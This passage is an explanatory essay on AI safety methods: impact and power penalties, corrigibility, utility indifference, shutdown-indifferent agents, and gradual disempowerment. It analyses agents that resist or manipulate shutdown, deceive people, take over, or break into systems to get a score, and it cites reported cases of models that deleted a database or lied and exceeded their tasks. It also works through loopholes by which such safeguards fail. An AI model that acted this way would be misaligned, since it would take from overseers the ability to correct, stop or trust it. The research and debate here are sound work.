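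Turner later changed his mind about using the agent's own goal, and wrote that penalising average gains across many goals leads to more sensible behaviour. This would help with the machine that has to reach for its wire, since moving an arm towards a wire does little for most goals. But Armstrong's objection applies to both versions. Turner still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, but said his final equation was not it.

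Nobody appears to have published a fix for that equation, or tested it in an environment where an agent could do something useful without gaining power. Nayebi gives AUP a smaller role in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, using an extended version as one of five parts of an agent's goal, alongside parts for deferring to people and preserving their access to the off-switch. The parts have a strict order of priority, so the agent cannot trade its deference to people for a higher task reward. In Turner's formula, by contrast, a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty for gaining power.

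## Can limits on side effects and limits on power be combined?

A designer who fears both the escaped virus and a takeover could subtract two penalties from an agent's reward, one for side effects and one for gaining power. But each penalty depends on a measure, and a superintelligent agent has a reason to look for plans that the measure misses. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit an agent's power without measuring it. Others have ranked the safeguards by priority, or given the agent a single goal meant to cover both dangers.

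### An agent that accepts correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets people change it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as the off-switch breaks, the system repairs it or at least tells someone. Any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

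Corrigibility limits the kind of power that matters most in a takeover. A corrigible system is allowed to read textbooks and build factories, which a general penalty on power would discourage, but it is not allowed to take away people's ability to stop it.

Soares and colleagues considered making a system corrigible by penalising it for actions such as deceiving people or blocking its off-switch. They rejected this because the system would still want to mislead people, so it would search for ways of doing so that the designers' definition of deception did not cover. They compared the idea to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element, and thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Stuart Armstrong, one of the group, later found a loophole of this kind in Turner's formula. The objection applies equally to side effects, since a system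 that saves money by polluting has a reason to look for pollution that its impact measure misses.

They tried instead to design a goal that gives an agent no reason to resist shutdown. In their model, the agent acts once, people decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from its normal work but only 2 from shutting down on request, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects 50 from shutting down, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

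*Utility indifference* is an attempt to balance the two. The agent receives its normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a utility for shutting down properly, U_S, plus a correction:

f = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed]

E is the expected value given the agent's first action. The correction makes the agent expect the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not sacrifice any value to change the chance of a press.

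Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey a shutdown command reduces the agent's normal utility by 1 unit, and that a shutdown would be 1,000 units worse if the machines ignored the command. If the agent leaves the command out, the correction rises by enough to cancel the loss of 1,000, and the agent keeps the 1 unit. It therefore builds machines that nobody can stop, even though it has no wish to resist anyone, because the correction has made it indifferent to the damage.

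The agent may also arrange its own shutdown when it is unlucky. Suppose it receives 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. If the agent couldn't reach its own button, it might instead plan to do something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people would press it.

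*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later presented a safety layer that gives an agent a reason to protect the layer's important parts. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but noted that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break it.

Even a perfectly corrigible system could cause a catastrophe by accident. If a virus escapes from the system's laboratory, the system will let people shut it down, but the shutdown won't contain the virus. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proved that an agent can accept shutdown, leave its off switch alone and still do more harm than good on average.

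### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the six assumptions of a theorem he published in 2024. Most require the agent to be consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Another is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with its shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will usually favour preventing its shutdown.

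In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes a remedy: train an agent to have ordinary preferences between two runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would rather make ten paperclips than five before a shutdown on Monday, but it would have no preference between a shutdown on Monday and one on Friday, however many more paperclips it could make by Friday.

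Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them exactly equally. Someone who can't choose between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains probably still can't choose if the mountain hotel adds a free coffee. If they had valued the two holidays exactly equally, the coffee would have made them prefer the mountains. Similarly, a few extra paperclips by Friday do not make Thornley's agent prefer to keep running.

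With some further assumptions, Thornley showed that such an agent compares plans separately for each length of run and ignores how a plan changes the chance of each length. Suppose people are equally likely to switch an agent off after one day, when it will have earned 10 units, or after two, when it will have earned 20. The agent can use 1 unit to disable its off switch and almost certainly run for two days. An ordinary agent disables the switch because it expects about 19 units if it does and 15 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 for a one-day run and 20 with 19 for a two-day run. It leaves the switch alone because that earns more for either length.

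However, it might still destroy the switch by accident. Suppose the switch stands in a doorway and going around it lowers the agent's score by 0.1. The agent compares 10 with 9.9 and 20 with 19.9, and drives through the switch in both cases. This is the same problem as with the machinery on the building site. An agent that doesn't care whether people can switch it off has no reason to be careful with the equipment they need to do so. Designers would have to protect the switch some other way, such as by adding a penalty for damaging it. So a limit on side effects could be useful even to someone who worries only about power.

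Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in gridworlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still performing well in each. This result is encouraging, but a small agent in a gridworld has few opportunities to damage its off switch as a side effect of its task.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a different kind of limit, on how persistently and independently an agent pursues its goals and how rigid its preferences are. They would adjust these traits through a language model's internal activity, but have not tested the idea.

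### Giving people more power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggest that an AI system should aim only to increase people's power. It would try to leave people able to achieve as many different goals as possible, without guessing which ones they actually want. Turner and Krakovna defined a catastrophe as the destruction of this ability, so a pandemic and a takeover would both score very badly under the system's objective.

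In this method, a goal is an event that somebody might want, such as being in a certain place at noon. For each goal, the system estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried. It assumes that people act partly out of habit and make mistakes. It also assumes that they expect the worst from the system unless it has committed itself to behaving in a certain way. It then calculates

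X = the sum over all possible goals of V²

power = log₂ X

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, or 1 bit of power. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, the person can achieve any one of them with a probability of 1/2. X is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the power is 0 bits. The power is lower because squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

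At each moment, the system receives the reward

−(the sum over all people of 1/X)^η

where η is slightly more than 1 and discourages the system from sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another. Suppose two people each have one choice between two certain outcomes. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the reward is −1. If the system takes away one person's choice, that person's term rises to 1. The sum is then more than 1 however many options the other person gains, so the system can never make up for the loss by giving more power to somebody else.

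The system maximises this reward only "softly", meaning it chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, an action with a long-term value of −1 would be 32 times as likely as one with a value of −2. They worry that their measure leaves out some important part of power, and that a system that fully maximised the measure might destroy that part. But a system that chooses softly always has some chance of choosing a terrible action, which they noticed in an example where one type of switch destroys the world.

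Their experiment used a gridworld in which a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. This demonstrates the basic idea well, but only with one simulated person in a tiny world.

The mathematics also suggests that such a system would often follow instructions, because people have more power when they know how it will respond to a request. It would hesitate before an irreversible action, because people could not change their minds afterwards. In one simple model, where a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the system asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. A single goal therefore produces some of the behaviour designers want from an impact measure and some of what they want from corrigibility.

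This approach does not reliably protect the off-switch. Heitzig and Potham considered a system that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Suppose a person has the equivalent of 100 options with the system's help and a 1% chance of using each button at every opportunity. The system always disables the destroy button, but it disables the pause button too only if the person would have about one option without its help. If the chance of the person using the destroy button is 0.1%, the system leaves that button working only if the person would keep at least 92 options without the system. A superintelligent system that thought itself indispensable might therefore refuse to let people switch it off, believing this was for their benefit.

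This method also sets no limit on how much power the system gains for itself, unlike a power penalty. Heitzig and Potham imagined a system that opens boxes full of switches, most of which have labels that only the system can read. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the others, because handing them over would only delay opening the next box. Both gain power, but the system gains more. The same could happen in research if only the system could understand some discoveries. A penalty on the system's own power would discourage it from opening the boxes at all.

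The system might also deceive people. In another example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to achieve her goal and the other has only a 1/3 chance. If the system makes each of them wrongly expect the other to defect, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. This earns the system more reward, because the reward depends heavily on the less powerful person. Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power as the system measures it. But people who can't trust what the system tells them would find it harder to notice when its measure is wrong.

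### Putting the safeguards in order

Nayebi keeps separate safeguards and ranks them. His agent has five values, from most to least important:

1. Deference: it waits for a person's approval before it acts.
2. Access to the off-switch: it does not change the chance that the switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Low impact: it avoids changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, as in AUP.
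5. The task: it does its job as well as the other four values allow.

The agent multiplies its score on each value by a weight and adds the results. The task score has an upper limit, so large enough gaps between the weights make the total behave like a strict ranking of the values. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. If the agent acts without approval, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, which lowers its total by 20 points. The most it could gain in return is 19 points (12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task), so it waits for approval.

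Nayebi proved that in a single round, with large enough gaps, the best policy always waits for approval, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible. This holds even if the agent and the person each know things the other does not. To show that people also benefit on average, he assumed that they stop the agent whenever their information suggests stopping is better, and that shutting it down at the start does no harm on average.

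He also extended the result to several rounds, to agents that create other agents with the same five values, and to values that the agent has learned with small errors. But this theorem covers only extremely impatient agents. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is the discount rate. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the combined weights, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8. That puts γ below 1/9, which means the agent must value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Widening the gaps does not remove this limit. An agent that runs a long research project would care much more about the future, so the theorem would not apply to it.

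The guarantee also disappears if somebody hacks the agent and changes its values. Nayebi showed that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. An agent could be built to misbehave only when some calculation finishes, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will finish. Inspectors can check a limited number of the agent's steps, but it might misbehave afterward.

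The order of the values largely matches Turner's view of what to protect first. Deference and access to the switch keep people in control, and truthfulness protects the information they need to use that control. The limit on side effects ranks fourth, ahead of the task. Nayebi chose this order to build a corrigible agent, so it is not evidence that takeovers are more likely than accidents.

Ranking low impact above the task could make the agent much less useful. In our example, a plan that lowers the low-impact score by 0.5 loses 2.5 points, and a better task score can make up at most 2 of them. The agent will therefore prefer a plan with no impact, however valuable the other plan is. Designers using a strict ranking would need to choose the goals in the impact measure so that useful work hardly affects them.

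The truthfulness value also doesn't prevent a system from misleading people without saying anything false. The laboratory system could accurately describe its progress, leave out the faulty seal and ask for approval to continue. A person acting sensibly on that information would approve. Soares and colleagues expected an agent to find this kind of loophole when designers penalise a particular definition of deception.

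### Rules in plain language

AI companies also write both kinds of limit as instructions. In its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to consider the harmful side effects of their actions, especially those that are hard to reverse, and to keep them small. Under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI forbids them to adopt further goals as ends in themselves, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials.

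The words "as ends in themselves" matter because a system may want power only as a means to something else, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. OpenAI addresses this with a separate rule that a model should stay within the scope of action people have agreed to. That rule forbids the break-in whatever the agents' motive, and applying it doesn't require measuring how much power they gained.

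In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, and not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid drastic or irreversible actions and to be especially careful before destructive ones, since that is often the best time to stop and ask. Claude is meant to give this kind of safety a very high priority, generally above its other values. But Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement to weigh these priorities together, whereas Nayebi's agent can never trade a higher value for a lower one.

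Writing limits in plain language avoids some of the problems with formulas. A model that understands ordinary English can tell that deleting a customer's database is worse than moving a file, without counting how many states of the world each action makes unreachable. But a rule helps only if training makes the model follow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew that they lacked permission and went ahead anyway. Developers therefore need to test what models do as well as whether they understand their instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a test of how it responds to shutdown.

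### Which safeguard would catch which case?

The table applies three safeguards to four cases: the escaped virus, a takeover, the deletion of Lemkin's database and the break-in at Hugging Face. The power penalty here applies only to gains in power. A corrigible system accepts correction and does not interfere with people's ability to stop it, but it need not ask for approval before every action.

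| Case | Side-effect penalty | Power penalty | Corrigibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escaped virus | Yes, if the measure covers harm to people. The system then has a reason to look for faults and repair them. | No. The escape brings the system no power. | Usually not. People can stop the system, but they cannot recall the virus. |
| Takeover | Probably, since a takeover changes so much. The penalty has to work before the system controls what it measures. | Yes, unless the system finds a way to gain power that the measure misses. | Yes. A takeover would remove people's ability to correct the system. |
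| Deleted database | Yes, if the measure counts lost records. | No. The agent could already edit the database and gained nothing by deleting it. | Not by itself. The agent could accept correction afterwards, but a rule requiring approval would have stopped it beforehand. |
| Break-in for a score | Probably, if the measure counts lost privacy and the cost of repairs. Copying files may otherwise look like a small change. | Yes, if the measure covers many goals. A measure based only on passing the test might record almost no gain. | Only in part. The agents would stop when told to, but somebody would first have to notice the attack. |

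## Would either safeguard help when many developers and AI systems compete?

A penalty that worked perfectly on one AI system would protect people only from that system. Other companies could still build systems without the penalty, and would have a commercial reason to do so if the penalty made systems less useful. Near the end of his 2020 series, Turner gave this as one reason for not being very excited about restraining advanced AI with impact measures.

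### What a limit costs

Turner thought impact measures had a high *alignment tax*, safety researchers' term for what is given up to make a system safe. He wrote that even an agent with his ideal penalty would be uncompetitive at many tasks, though he thought it could compete at jobs with a limited scope, such as putting apples on plates, construction and perhaps answering questions.

An impact penalty also slows development, since Turner wanted designers to start with a harsh penalty and relax it slowly. A competitor who starts with a mild penalty may be selling a product while the harsh penalty still keeps the careful designers' agent from doing anything.

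Competition could weaken a limit, as adding one plan to the earlier takeover example shows. The modest plan earned 6 with a penalty of 0.05λ, and the takeover earned 10 with a penalty of 0.9λ. The new plan is ambitious but harmless, and it earns 8 with a penalty of 0.2λ. At a λ of 20, the agent chooses the modest plan. If a company lowers λ to 10, its agent chooses the ambitious plan, earning a third more without causing harm. Its competitors now have a reason to lower λ too, and one of them may try 2 in the hope of gaining even more. With λ at 2, the takeover scores 8.2 after its penalty and the ambitious plan scores 7.6, so the agent takes over.

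Turner thought impact measures would be most useful in a world where people can build powerful AI but do not know how to align it. He wrote that the first person in that world to set the limit too loosely, or to drop it, "ends the game". Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping a strict limit through any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten keep it is about 60% for one year and 8% for five. The real odds might be worse, since a developer that loosens its limit puts pressure on the others to do the same.

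It is less clear that one lapse would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other systems were about as capable, an unrestrained system might not have the overwhelming advantage that would make a takeover easy. But systems that avoid gaining power would be worse at containing one that seeks it, so if most developers kept to the limit on power-seeking, a developer that broke it could have a larger advantage.

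### Have AI companies accepted such costs?

Developers sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI was giving up something valuable, because people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

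But the delay was short. OpenAI, which was competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers, released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had also briefly paused training its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Removing internet access limits what a model can do whatever its goals are, and doesn't require anyone to measure impact or power. But many customers would have little use for an agent that couldn't go online.

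The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is an example of the pressure Turner described, because a developer with no lead falls behind if it pauses alone.

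Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost.

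Holding back a release does not by itself slow the research behind it. Anthropic wrote in October that policies against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with measures addressing the pace of development. It planned to publish a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's broader strategy of building leading models while setting an example of responsible practice, because he thought it encouraged other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as copy the good practices.

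These decisions show that competition does not always override caution. But both companies could end their pauses at any time, whereas a penalty on impact or power would have to stay in place as long as the system ran. The pledge that Anthropic dropped is a closer comparison because it was a standing commitment that would have become harder to keep as competitors caught up.

### Could a limited agent protect everyone else?

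If some developers will not limit their systems, we might want a safe system to stop the dangerous ones. Turner accepted that an agent with his penalty probably could not do this, because stopping an unaligned superintelligence early would take a great deal of power and the penalty restricts well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones. He saw little sense in a "low-impact singleton" (a singleton is one agent that controls the whole world).

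A penalty on side effects could also discourage an agent from stopping a catastrophe. Suppose one company's AI system will take over unless another company's agent intervenes. If the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, it includes the takeover. A measure that counts every large change from that baseline would therefore penalise the agent for preventing the takeover.

Turner replied that such an agent could still do useful work. Its reward function contains some information about what people want, even if the function is badly incomplete, so an agent rewarded for making paperclips will make some. Because the agent has not gained power over people, they can switch it off if they dislike what it is doing, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied.

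One commenter objected that a penalty that prevents only catastrophes still allows smaller harms. People might accept those harms from a system reducing the risk of human extinction, but not from one inventing a better consumer product. The best use for Turner's agent may therefore be limited safety work, such as answering researchers' technical questions, where the benefit could be large without the agent needing much power.

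Another reader asked about an agent that makes its owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense by inventing a much better solar cell. Turner answered that his idealised penalty does not directly count power gained by the user. This makes the agent more attractive to buy, but it means a strict limit on an AI system's power does not limit the power of the company or government that owns it.

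Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned whether low impact is the right aim when AI is changing the world quickly. People would want AI systems to help them enforce agreements, manage new technologies and improve institutions, all of which would have large effects. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the intended ones. He thought low impact would make sense if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident, but he considered that unlikely. He expected the world to go wrong over months or years, as people relied on AI more and understood less of what was happening.

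### Losing power when nobody takes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this might happen. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the importance of this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

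Anyone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to earn money, and customers have money from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI systems did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

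States would also have less reason to listen to people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate, but one funded by taxes on AI companies does not. Culture could lose a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep it going without human believers.

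Each change makes the others harder to resist. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits influencing it. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that did not. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, they could not afford land, energy or food because AI systems had more profitable uses for them.

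Limiting each system's impact might do very little to limit the combined impact of many systems. Suppose a firm uses an agent to replace its accountant. If the agent had done nothing, the firm would have bought a competitor's agent a week later, so compared with that baseline, the agent has cost the accountant one week's wages. A million agents could each have an equally small measured impact while together putting a million accountants out of work. Designers could instead compare the world with one in which all the agents did nothing. But each agent would then be penalized for the whole transformation, and the safest choice for each might be to do no work.

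The agents don't need to gain power either. Each could do the same bookkeeping with the same access for years while accountants as a group lost their bargaining power. A corrigible agent would let its owner switch it off, but the owner would not want to. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

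This does not refute Turner's conjecture, because he set aside the risks of many competing systems when he stated it. Kulveit and colleagues agree with half of his reasoning, since the catastrophe they describe is people losing control of the future. But they do not think this requires an AI system to take control for the sake of its own goal.

This outcome may not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents an argument that a single system designed to promote human welfare could have reason to leave people with formal authority but no real influence. People's ability to overrule the system is an obstacle to it, and losing that ability may count as only a small harm under a welfare goal. A limit on the system's power would help in that case, because one system would be removing a check on itself.

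### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed criticism is in the online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The critic points out that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AI systems do not earn wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax them heavily and give people the money. The critic also finds it hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could lose control if their AI advisers were truthful, since the advisers would warn them and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement.

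On this view, the more likely result is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. The critic guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power, even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. People would also have more time to understand and respond to a slow process than to a sudden takeover.

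This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is less reassuring for people who own little capital. It also doesn't support either safeguard, because a penalty on an AI system's own power would not stop its owners from gaining control over everyone else. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could add that much depends on what "alignment" means. A system might do what its developer wants and approves of, and still take part in a process that almost nobody wants.

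Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that in such scenarios feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people would organise, protest and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. That seems right, though he also expects major social conflict, which could itself be dangerous.

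Resistance works only if people can act together. In a discussion titled *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors said that even giving each person a perfectly loyal AI representative might not enable this, but was unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at once. Several small states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate a settlement, or the diplomats might compete to make threats that their states could not take back, and states with weaker diplomats might refuse any deal for fear of a trick they could not detect.

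There is little direct evidence on any of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes a person's disempowerment in a particular situation from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests the two may be connected: if people working with AI systems produced work that was systematically out of line with human values, and outcompeted people working alone, more and more important work might drift away from what people value. But harm in individual conversations does not show that whole societies are losing control.

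### What became of the research

Even in 2020, Turner thought the best reason to study impact measures was *deconfusion*, which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, people used to argue that AI would not seek power because chimpanzees do not try to take over the planet. With a formal definition of power, they could instead argue about which goals an AI system is likely to have and what those goals would lead it to do.

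In a comment on Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up conceptual confusion, and said she too had moved on from them. But she thought the work on power-seeking was worthwhile and asked Turner why he wished he had stopped it sooner.

Turner answered that it was better than nothing, but he doubted that anyone would look back and say people might never have solved alignment without his work on power-seeking. Krakovna found this plausible, since researchers might build on his definitions to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within a safe set of options.

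The work was also useful to her even without a working penalty. She had often shown Turner's paper to colleagues at DeepMind when explaining why agents with different goals would want the same means, and found that a formal conference paper persuaded them better than older, less technical arguments. She thought that convincing researchers that alignment is hard could help them coordinate not to build artificial general intelligence. Such coordination would directly address the competition between developers, which a penalty inside one company's system cannot do.
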